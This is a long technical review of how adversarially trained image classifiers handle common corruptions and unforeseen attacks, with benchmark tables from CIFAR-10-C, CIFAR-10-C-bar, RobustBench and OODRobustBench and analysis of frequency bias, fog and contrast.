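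In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and then gradually restored them. The accuracy of standard convolutional networks first rose to about 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the attack's higher frequencies returned. Networks with L-infinity adversarial training showed no such collapse, and the attack's low and middle frequencies already caused some of their loss in accuracy.

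The contrast may be less sharp on larger images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares L-infinity attacks on ImageNet networks and finds that the standard network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, though it still relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained network. All of these experiments show the frequencies at which an attacker finds errors, but not that reliance on those frequencies causes the accuracy losses on fog.

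The low-pass network in the table is a more direct test because its filter forces it to use broad structure. Like the adversarially trained network, it gains a lot on glass blur and pixelation and loses on fog and contrast, so a preference for low frequencies can produce this general pattern without adversarial training. The low-pass network's average was also higher, at 83.0% against 81.0%. But its gains on noise were much smaller, so adversarial training must do more than remove fine detail. One reason for the smaller gains is that Gaussian noise also has low-frequency components, which a low-pass filter lets through.

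Chan and colleagues trained a network to rely more on low frequencies. They added a loss term that rewards a high low-frequency score for the loss gradient at each image, computed from the gradient's Fourier transform. With otherwise standard training, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% on Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 55.1% on glass blur. It fell from 75.1% to 73.5% on contrast and hardly changed on fog. The network still had zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so a moderate shift towards low frequencies does not by itself protect against adversarial attacks.

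They also tried the term in both directions on a network trained with one-step FGSM attacks:

| Push during training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards high frequencies | 83.2% | 67.2% | 50.9% | 62.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% |
| Towards low frequencies | 79.9% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% |

The results move in the predicted directions, but other changes in the networks could explain some of them. Without the extra term, the FGSM network had catastrophic overfitting, with an accuracy of 0.01% under PGD. Pushing the network towards low frequencies raised this to 46.3%, so it changed much more than the network's frequency preference. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, which could account for the whole drop on contrast and most of the drop on fog. Pushing the network towards high frequencies gives better evidence, because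 accuracy on fog and contrast improved while clean accuracy fell slightly, though these results still varied by three or four points between runs.

*Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports a case in which a low-frequency preference made noise more harmful. The preference came from L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and is unrelated to L2 attacks. The regularised network did better than the baseline on low-resolution images but lost accuracy faster as Gaussian noise increased. Relying on broad structure probably helps in general when images lack detail, but it helps with noise only if the network can also handle the noise's low-frequency part.

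### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were the whole story, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by building "fog noise", a random sum of waves:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2).$$

Each U_{i,j} is a wave pattern with norm 1, and each σ_{i,j} matches that wave's typical strength in the fog corruption, so fog noise has the same average spectrum as fog. A network was trained on images with this noise and tested on the fog corruption.

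| Fog severity | Standard training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, by 28 points at the strongest, even though the heat map showed that training had made the network more robust to low-frequency waves. Robustness to each wave separately therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a corruption made mostly of those waves.

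Natural images have most of their content at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but cannot do the same with broad structure. This seems plausible, and it fits their finding that removing low frequencies reduces accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

The spectrum of fog also records only the average strength of each wave, not how the waves line up with each other or with the picture. Real fog adds a cloud and fades the picture underneath. Fog noise adds random light and dark patches but, apart from clipping, leaves the picture at full strength, so training on it doesn't expose a network to faded pictures.

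Fading may explain why fog and contrast are so much worse than brightness for adversarially trained networks. At severity 5, the contrast corruption removes 85% of each pixel's difference from the average colour, and Kireev and colleagues measured the length of that change as 9.51. The full difference is therefore about 9.51/0.85 ≈ 11.2, or 0.20 per pixel value, and the remaining 15% is about 0.030 per value. An attacker allowed to change each value by 8/255 ≈ 0.031 could wipe out much of what is left of the picture, so patterns that faint are of little use to a network trained to withstand such an attacker. Brightness mostly shifts the pixel values without fading the picture.

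This conjecture can't be complete, because Kireev and colleagues found some loss on fog and contrast even with L2 training at small radii, where the permitted change is much too small to erase the picture. But it fits a result on larger images. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-100 network on images with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, and clean accuracy stayed the same. So training on a low-frequency change can help with fog if the change resembles what fog does to a picture.

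The frequency explanation accounts well for the gains on noise, blur and pixelation, and for the order of the heat maps. But it can't predict which low-frequency corruptions accuracy will fall on, or what training would help.

### Attempts to gain at both ends

Training on more varied images works better than training on any single kind of noise. Yin and colleagues tried AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations tuned for clean accuracy, with its brightness and contrast operations removed. Accuracy on their 15 corruptions was 86.1%, against 77.3% for standard training, and it improved on every corruption except pixelation. It reached 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, though the mixture still included other changes to colour and tone that may have helped prepare the network for these corruptions.

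Saikia and colleagues trained two specialist networks and averaged their predictions. For high frequencies, they fine-tuned a network on Gaussian noise and blur, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring values in the output of its first layer. For low frequencies, they used the contrast training described above. On ImageNet-100, the specialists had average corruption errors of 31.5% and 39.1%, and averaging their predictions reduced this to 25.9%. Some of that gain comes from using two networks. But two networks that each trained on all the same image changes, without the first-layer penalty, had an error of 29.0%, so specialisation seems to add something. The specialist pair had a clean error of 11.7%, compared with 16.0% for the high-frequency specialist alone.

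Classifiers can also be trained on the waves directly. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added random single waves to the operations in AugMix. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%, while clean error rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%. Although the waves covered all frequencies, the method did worse than plain AugMix on the strongest contrast corruptions in CIFAR-100-C. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliably robustness to single waves predicts robustness to corruptions that contain them.

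Methods that constrain frequencies inside the network have had smaller effects. Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, let a ResNet-20 learn which frequencies to block at each layer. Compared with standard training, this raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.8% on fog and from 70.9% to 73.4% on contrast. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a penalty that favours low-frequency activity raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 68.3% to 68.6%, a difference that could easily come from the random seed, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

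None of these remedies has been shown to recover the losses on fog and contrast while keeping the protection of adversarial training at 8/255. Most of them start from standard training and target only corruptions. Soklaski and colleagues also tested attacks, but only ones that add one wave to every image, which are far weaker than PGD.

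## When a test shift counts as unforeseen

A change in the test images or in the attack is unforeseen if training neither included nor closely imitated it, but deciding what counts as close imitation is hard. Training on changes in contrast, as Saikia and colleagues did, is useful to anyone who expects fog, but it gives little idea of how the network would handle a change it was not prepared for.

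Results on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs that a program has redrawn in other visual styles, illustrate how much a classifier can gain when its training anticipates the test shift. In tests by Kireev and colleagues on 100 classes, a network with standard training classified 16.6% of these pictures correctly. Adding stylized pictures to the training data, at 28 in every batch of 128, raised this to 62.5% without reducing accuracy on clean images. No method that trained without stylized pictures got above 20.8%.

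### The benchmark's rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how classifiers cope with new corruptions, as people do with a new Instagram filter. Their rule for ImageNet-C allows researchers to train on any images and to augment them with the usual crops and mirror images, as well as other distortions. They discourage training on the test corruptions, because the score would then overstate the network's robustness, and they ask researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly.

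Their example of a permitted distortion is uniform noise, which adds to each pixel value a random number drawn evenly from a fixed range. This seems much the same problem as Gaussian noise. If a classifier's answer depends on a weighted sum of many pixel values, the total effect of many small independent changes is close to normally distributed, whichever distribution each change comes from. Training such a classifier on uniform noise with the right standard deviation should therefore prepare it for Gaussian noise almost as well as training on Gaussian noise would, so a researcher could follow the rule exactly and still know a good deal about the test.

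Knowledge of the test can also enter through tuning. A researcher who tries ten noise levels and reports the one with the best CIFAR-10-C score has tuned on the test corruptions, even if no network trained on them. The researcher can avoid this by choosing all settings on the benchmark's four extra corruption types and then running the main 15 once.

Kireev and colleagues instead chose their training radii on the main 15 corruptions, as several earlier papers had done, and checked afterwards that the four extra types led to almost the same choices. They argue that picking one number from a short list leaves little room for overfitting. This seems right, since radii next to the best one scored within 0.3 points of it. But the choice still depends on which corruptions the researcher expects. In their L2 training results, the best of the eight radii is 0.2 for the three noise corruptions and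 0.08 for the other 12. Someone who tuned on noise alone would lose about a point on the rest.

The four extra corruption types cannot reveal this kind of dependence very well, because they come from the same families as the main 15. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) conclude in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the official validation set is too similar to the test set to check whether a method works on anything different.

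### Overlap without identical corruptions

Training on Gaussian noise is the clearest case of overlap with the test. Kireev and colleagues print the scores of models trained this way in grey to show that they were partly trained on the test, and warn that leaving Gaussian noise out of the average would not be enough to remove the overlap. When half of the training images had Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 91.2% on shot noise and from 51.4% to 87.3% on impulse noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10-C averages recalculated without the corruptions most like Gaussian noise.

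| Corruptions in the average | Standard training | Gaussian noise on half of images | L2 adversarial training, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Without Gaussian noise | 76.6% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| Without all three noises | 80.1% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Without the noises and glass blur | 82.2% | 84.3% | 84.4% |

Noise training's lead over standard training shrinks from about ten points to eight when only Gaussian noise is removed, and to less than four when all three noises are. Glass blur is a less obvious relative, but it swaps neighbouring pixels at random, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaved more like noise than blur for the methods they studied. Without it the lead is about two points. (Removing the corruptions on which a method does best always reduces its lead, so the last row may be too harsh.)

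Other methods overlap with the test in less obvious ways. In the adversarial noise training of Rusak and colleagues, the noise-generating network also passes some Gaussian noise through to its output. AugMix leaves out operations that match a test corruption by name, but it includes posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that posterised images look rather like JPEG-compressed ones.

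Mintun and colleagues used motion blur to show that a corruption left out of training can still resemble the training images. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on a single type of image operation, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does. None of the operations was motion blur. Networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifting the picture sideways, still did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while colour operations gave no gain. Several overlaid, shifted copies look like a blurred picture, so the geometric networks had in effect trained on something close to the test.

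### Measuring how similar two changes are

To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between image changes. They started with a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and took the values in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x) for an image x. They then described a change t by its average effect on those values:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

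The average runs over 100 images. Two changes are similar if they move the network's internal values in a similar way, even if they alter different pixels.

A training method usually applies many different changes, so there are several ways to measure its distance from a corruption. Comparing the average training change with the average corruption predicts error poorly, as an experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until there was almost no impulse noise left, apparently because networks need only a few relevant examples.

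They therefore used the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest single change in a large sample A of training changes:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

They call this the minimal sample distance, and computed it with samples of 100,000 changes. To test whether it predicts errors, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic image operations. The rank correlation between distance and error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90. Adding solarising, which makes some pixels bright, brought a training set much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur.

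The measure works poorly for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), and it doesn't explain AutoAugment's performance on fog. It is good evidence that similarity matters for most corruptions, but a large distance doesn't prove that a corruption is new to a network.

Mintun and colleagues also tested how much overlap is needed by drawing 100,000 changes from AugMix and training networks on small subsets of them. About 1,000 random changes did as well as the full method. The 100 or so changes closest to CIFAR-10-C slightly beat full AugMix, while choosing the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by around five points. So a training method can benefit even if only a small fraction of its images resemble the test, and nobody looking at typical training images would notice the resemblance.

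### CIFAR-10-C-bar

If similarity explains much of the progress on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy should fall on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar. Mintun and colleagues built such a set, CIFAR-10-C-bar (written with a bar over the final C). They adapted 30 new corruptions from online image filters and noise patterns, and gave each one ten strengths at which people could still recognise the picture.

They then sampled 100,000 possible sets of ten corruptions. Harder corruptions tend to be further from the old ones, so choosing by distance alone would have produced a harder test. They therefore considered only sets on which a baseline network had nearly the same error rate as on the original benchmark. For each remaining set, they measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest old one and calculated how much each corruption added to the average. After ten repetitions, they kept the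 ten corruptions with the largest contributions. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any training method performed.

The chosen corruptions include a checkerboard of hidden squares, random lines, sparkles, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion, and a colour fringe like that of a cheap lens. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Change |
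|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (flips and crops) | 73.0% | 72.9% | −0.1 |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | −1.6 |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | −4.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | −6.8 |

All three methods still beat the baseline, but by smaller margins. AugMix keeps about 70% of its original lead. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, keeps only a third of its lead and drops from second place to third.

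Even that third comes from one corruption, blue noise, a fine-grained random pattern on which Patch Gaussian cuts the error rate from 42.9% to 9.0%. On the other nine corruptions its average accuracy works out at 74.5%, compared with 74.6% for the baseline, so a selection that left out blue noise would have shown no gain. On the colour fringe it is almost 17 points worse than the baseline. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is much like impulse noise and that their measure may have wrongly classed it as distant.

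The new set does not seem to be harder in general. All seven augmentation methods did worse on its ImageNet version than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points, but the changes for five strong networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.4.

Mintun and colleagues did not test any network trained with L-infinity or L2 adversarial training. The closest method they tested was adversarial noise training, whose lead over the baseline fell from 9.3 points on ImageNet-C to 3.8 on the new set. That method trains on noise much larger than L-infinity or L2 perturbations, so the result is only weak evidence of how adversarial training would perform.

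One proposal is to split corruptions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, as with data in any other learning problem. CIFAR-10-C has only 15 test types, so a method can easily fit them by accident. A held-out group of corruptions unlike those 15 would reveal this, until researchers started tuning on that group too.

### Does adversarial training foresee noise?

L-infinity and L2 adversarial training seem at first to use no knowledge of the test. The attack computes each perturbation from the network's gradients, and nothing in the procedure refers to noise, blur or weather. Kireev and colleagues describe the method as having "no prior knowledge about the corruptions". At their best L2 radius, the training images also look clean. Some of the gains are on corruptions that hardly resemble noise. L2 training at radius 0.1 raised accuracy from 79.3% to 90.2% on JPEG compression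 and from 80.6% to 86.9% on frost.

The opposing argument is that a researcher could have forecast the improvement on Gaussian noise from the threat model, without running the benchmark. An L2 ball allows small changes equally in every direction, and Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. Training a network to resist changes within the ball pushes the decision boundary away on all sides, and under the half-space approximation of Ford and colleagues, this should also help with much larger random noise. There is no comparable reason to expect an improvement on fog.

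The scores fit this view fairly well. About two thirds of the gain from L2 training at radius 0.1 comes from the three noise corruptions. In the earlier table, the lead of L2 training over standard training falls from almost nine points on all 15 corruptions to a little over two without noise and glass blur. The lead of training on noise itself falls similarly. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, the public network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 led a standard network by 3.7 points on average, but trailed it by almost a point when the three noises and glass blur were excluded.

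The two sides are partly talking about different things. Adversarial training doesn't imitate the test images, so it follows the benchmark's rule more faithfully than training on uniform noise would. But it assumes that the changes to guard against are small and can affect each pixel separately, and noise fits the second half of that assumption far better than fog or contrast does. An improvement on noise is a real benefit, but the theory gave reason to expect it, and it is weak evidence of robustness to changes in general. The other corruptions test that better. Reporting the average both with and without the noise group lets readers judge this for themselves.

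Images that differ from the training set in content test a more distant shift. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, using the classes the two datasets share. Standard, L-infinity and L2 training all scored 33.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified but difficult photographs, L2 training scored 5.5% and standard training 5.9%. But adversarial training had gained less than a point on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, so there was little improvement to carry over.

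### Fog and snow chosen by an attacker

The attack can also be unforeseen, because an attacker can ignore the threat model that the defender trained on and change the same images in a different way. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter their adverts to get past blockers trained on earlier ones.

To test this, they turned several familiar distortions into attacks. The fog attack follows the gradient to adjust the random values behind the cloud pattern, step by step, until the classifier gives a particular wrong answer. The snow attack scatters flakes at random places and then adjusts their brightness and direction. A third attack covers the picture with striped textures, known as Gabor noise, and a fourth changes the numbers that JPEG compression stores. The suite also includes a warping attack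 and one that limits the total size of the pixel changes (their L1 norm).

In the examples that Kang and colleagues show, random versions of the four new distortions barely affected the classifier, while optimised versions produced confident mistakes, even though the optimised snow was lighter than the random snow. This is probably because most random fog patterns hardly move the image towards a wrong class, which is also why random noise is so much weaker than an attack of the same length. Random fog can still cause errors, as it does at the strongest severities of CIFAR-10-C.

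The strength of the attack matters as much as its type. One L2-trained network seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small but failed when it was large. Kang and colleagues therefore test each attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆ and compute a score they call UAR, for unforeseen adversarial robustness:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

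Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that training against the same attack achieved at that size, so a score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one trained against that attack. For example, a standard network scores 7.3 against L-infinity attacks. The ATA values for those attacks average about 60%, so the network's accuracy averages about 4%.

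The next table gives results for networks trained on ImageNet-100. The final column averages the scores for the six attacks that were not used to train any of these networks. The radii are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
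| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 0.6 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

At the best radii, adversarial training at least triples the average score against unforeseen attacks. But increasing the L-infinity training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 raises the L-infinity score while lowering the score on unforeseen attacks by almost five points. A researcher who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have concluded that the network trained at 16/255 was more robust. Training against both norms at once takes twice the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

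Fog is again the exception. Kang and colleagues report that L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog, including snow, warping and Gabor noise, which look nothing like L2 perturbations. Fog isn't especially hard to defend against for someone who expects it. Networks trained on the fog attack kept an accuracy of about 65% at its greatest strength, compared with 41% for snow and 13% for L-infinity attacks under the same arrangement. L2 training simply doesn't supply whatever a network needs to cope with fog, whether the fog is random or optimised. (The fog and snow results are for ImageNet-100 only.)

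Random augmentation can also help against unforeseen attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 13.2 on the six attacks with standard training and 23.2 with AugMix. Its fog score rose from 15.8 to 28.6. AugMix scores far below adversarial training overall, but it doesn't share adversarial training's weakness against fog.

The best training radius is also much larger for unforeseen attacks than for unforeseen corruptions. The best L2 radius in the table is 9.4, while Kireev and colleagues found that the best radius for random corruptions of the same 100 classes was below 0.2. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, but these can hardly explain a factor of about fifty. The loss of clean accuracy at a large radius may be worth accepting against an attacker who would otherwise succeed almost every time, but not against snow or blur that a standard network often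 handles well.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) tried to prepare for unforeseen attacks by choosing a broader threat model. They limited how much an image could change on the perceptual scale LPIPS, rather than how much its pixel values could change. They hoped that many different attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, would produce images close to the original on this scale. A network that resists all such images would then resist those attacks too.

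To find the worst image within this limit, Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks, which Kireev and colleagues describe. One treats both networks as linear for a single small step, solves the resulting equations approximately, and then searches for a point back inside the limit. The other turns the limit into a penalty and looks for the change δ that gives the highest value of

$$L(x+\delta)-\lambda\max\big(d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x+\delta)-\varepsilon,\,0\big).$$

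Here L is the classification loss and ε is the permitted distance. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it at a rate set by λ. If λ is too small, the attack can exceed the limit, and if it is too large, the attack is weaker than the limit allows, so the program usually tries five values. At ten steps per value, the search takes more than 100 forward passes per batch, compared with ten for PGD. Fast PAT, the version used for training, instead raises λ on a fixed schedule and uses 21 passes per batch.

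Kireev and colleagues used the penalty attack to test RLAT on CIFAR-10. RLAT withstood changes measured by LPIPS better than L2 training or Fast PAT did. This was not a fair test of Fast PAT as a defence, because they had set every method's radius to suit random corruptions. They note that Laidlaw and colleagues, who were concerned with attackers, used noticeably larger radii.

RLAT, which uses a perceptual threat model, is still weak on fog and contrast. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.7% for fog and 62.6% for contrast, compared with 88.5% and 76.4% for standard training. L2 training also did slightly better than RLAT on both. On ImageNet-R, the Fast PAT network scored 34.6%, a little above the 33.2% for standard training, although its clean accuracy was 15 points lower. The Fast PAT network was also larger, so the gain may not come from perceptual training.

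## What surveys of public robust models show

In their radius sweep, Kireev and colleagues varied little besides the perturbations, but they used mostly small networks and no extra training data. The most robust public classifiers are much larger, and many are also trained on additional photographs or synthetic images. RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, has a separate list for CIFAR-10-C that includes several of them. A larger survey, OODRobustBench, also tests models under adversarial attacks on the corrupted images.

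### Corruption accuracy without an attack

In August 2025, RobustBench listed 23 models for CIFAR-10-C, none from a paper later than 2022. Five of them can be compared fairly closely. One is a standard network, and the other four come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Those four share an architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, but differ in the norm used for training and in whether the training set included extra photographs. The last column is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy, in percentage points.

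| Training | Extra data | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (WideResNet-28-10) | No | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.32 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | No | 85.29% | 76.37% | 8.92 |
| L2, 0.5 | No | 90.90% | 84.90% | 6.00 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | 91.10% | 81.84% | 9.26 |
| L2, 0.5 | Yes | 94.74% | 87.68% | 7.06 |

All four adversarially trained networks are more accurate than the standard one on corrupted images, by 2.9 to 14.2 points. The L2 network trained with extra data also has nearly identical clean accuracy to the standard network.

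Ranking the networks by drop gives a different order from ranking them by corruption accuracy. The L2 network without extra data has the smallest drop of these networks, but the L2 network with extra data is 2.8 points more accurate on corrupted images. In the L-infinity pair, extra data raised corruption accuracy by 5.5 points and clean accuracy by 5.8, so the drop grew slightly. Across all 23 entries, the L2 network without extra data is 16th by corruption accuracy and eighth by drop. Corruption accuracy is the better measure for choosing a classifier for foggy or noisy pictures.

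The comparison with the standard network doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters and a WideResNet-28-10 about 36 million, and the list has no standard network of the larger size. Ordinary training choices also affect the score. Kireev and colleagues' standard WideResNet-28-10 scored 75.6%, about two points more than the one on RobustBench. The 2.9-point lead of L-infinity training without extra data is not much larger than that difference, and in the radius sweep a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 scored slightly lower than a standard one.

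On RobustBench, L2 training leads L-infinity training by 8.5 points without extra data and by 5.8 with it, but most of this gap is probably due to the training radius. By the rough conversion for spread-out gradients, training at 8/255 in L-infinity is like training at 1.4 in L2, nearly three times the radius used for the L2 networks. In the sweep, L2 training led by 5.6 points at the radii used on RobustBench, but by only 0.7 when each norm had its best radius.

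The rest of the list also suggests that a large network and extra data don't make up for an unsuitable radius. The best entry trained at 8/255, a WideResNet-70-16 with extra data, scores 82.82% and comes 18th. Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18, a far smaller network trained with their perceptual method, RLAT, and no extra data, comes 17th. Adding AugMix brings it to sixth. The two entries tied for first, at 92.78%, are an ensemble of heavily pruned networks and a network whose training combines data augmentation with injected noise.

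None of these scores can be used to measure robustness to attackers. In their survey, described below, Li, Wang and colleagues attacked the pruned ensemble and the network trained with RLAT and AugMix at 8/255, and their robust accuracies were 1.00% and 0.16%. The L-infinity WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data ranks 22nd of 23 on corruptions, but Croce and colleagues report that it withstands the standard attacks on 57.14% of images.

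Adversarially trained networks also show the familiar weakness on fog, which the average obscures. In the notes to the RobustBench code, Croce and colleagues test four public models on 1,000 images with the strongest fog. The standard network gets 74.4% right, and three networks trained with L-infinity perturbations get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The one that scores 31.1% trained on extra data and has the highest robust accuracy of the three, but it still scores far below the standard network. They add that adversarial training helps on average across CIFAR-10-C.

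### Attacking the corrupted images

An attacker may also alter a photograph that is already foggy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how much of a classifier's adversarial robustness survives when the images themselves change. They call this a dataset shift. For corruption c at severity s, the robust accuracy of classifier f is

$$R_{c,s}(f)=\mathbb{P}\big(f(c_s(x)+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\Delta\big).$$

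The program first corrupts the image x and then searches for a harmful perturbation δ within Δ, the threat model used in training. Classifying an image that has been both corrupted and attacked is much harder than classifying one from CIFAR-10-C alone, where δ is always zero.

The survey also includes four natural shifts for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections of photographs in the same ten classes. CINIC draws on ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10-R takes renditions from ImageNet-R for eight of the ten classes. The overall score gives corruptions and natural shifts equal weight:

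$$R_{\text{shift}}(f)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c,s}R_{c,s}(f)+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}R_k(f)\right).$$

R_k is the robust accuracy on natural test set k. Each natural set contributes one eighth of the score and each corruption type one thirtieth, so CIFAR-10-R counts almost four times as much as fog.

Combining this formula with the RobustBench results shows how much accuracy differs between the two halves. Without an attack, the L2 WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data has an overall shifted accuracy of 78.78%. It scores 87.68% on corruptions, so it must average about 69.9% on the natural shifts. The overall score therefore underestimates accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

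Running AutoAttack on 79 versions of the test data for hundreds of models would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. On the original test images, MM5's results for public RobustBench models were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's. The difference was larger for two models, and they used a stronger version of MM5 on those. They did not report this comparison for corrupted images.

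The survey covers 706 models. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. The other 15 were trained to resist other attacks or corruptions. Li and colleagues took 187 models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest, using 20 architectures and four adversarial training methods.

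On average, dataset shift lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, 20 for the CIFAR-10 L2 models and 27 for the ImageNet models. For the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, the average loss was 8 points on shot noise, 9 on Gaussian noise and 12 on impulse noise, but 30 on fog and 32 on contrast. Only CIFAR-10-R caused a larger loss, at 38 points.

These losses are large relative to the models' initial robust accuracy. The lines that Li and colleagues fitted to their results imply that the average L-infinity model's robust accuracy falls from about 44% to about 14% in fog and 12% under contrast changes, averaged over the five severities.

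Adversarially trained networks already did poorly on fog and contrast without an attack, and the frequency explanation accounts for part of that. The attack makes contrast harder still, because the strongest contrast corruption leaves an image so faint that an attacker limited to 8/255 can erase much of it. Some of the 32-point loss therefore comes from combining this corruption with this threat model, and no classifier, however well trained, could avoid that part completely.

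The next table gives results for the four WideResNet-70-16 networks from the RobustBench comparison. Each network was tested against attacks in its own norm, L-infinity or L2, so results are comparable only between networks with the same norm.

| Training | Extra data | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, dataset shift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | No | 57.24% | 35.90% | 21.3 |
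| L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | 66.03% | 42.58% | 23.5 |
| L2, 0.5 | No | 74.51% | 52.20% | 22.3 |
| L2, 0.5 | Yes | 80.56% | 56.18% | 24.4 |

Extra data again increased the loss of robust accuracy under shift, while improving robust accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. Li and colleagues report that, in general, models that are more robust on the original images lose more robustness under shift, and they see this as a sign of diminishing returns. But which model loses more can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the model's original robust accuracy. The best L-infinity model on the original images fell from 70.76% to 44.49%, a loss of 26.3 points or 37%. A much weaker one fell from 43.33% to 25.35%, a loss of 18.0 points or 41%.

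### How well the original score predicts the shifted one

A model's robust accuracy on the original images predicts its robust accuracy on most corrupted images well. Li and colleagues removed models whose clean and robust accuracies added up to less than 110 points, which left 557. For each corruption, they then fitted a straight line and computed R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

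The table gives the fitted lines for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, where x is robust accuracy (in percent) on the original images. The last two columns give R² for predicting accuracy without any attack from clean accuracy.

| Corruption | Predicted robust accuracy | R², robust accuracy | R², accuracy, adversarial training | R², accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98x − 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
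| Pixelation | 0.93x − 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
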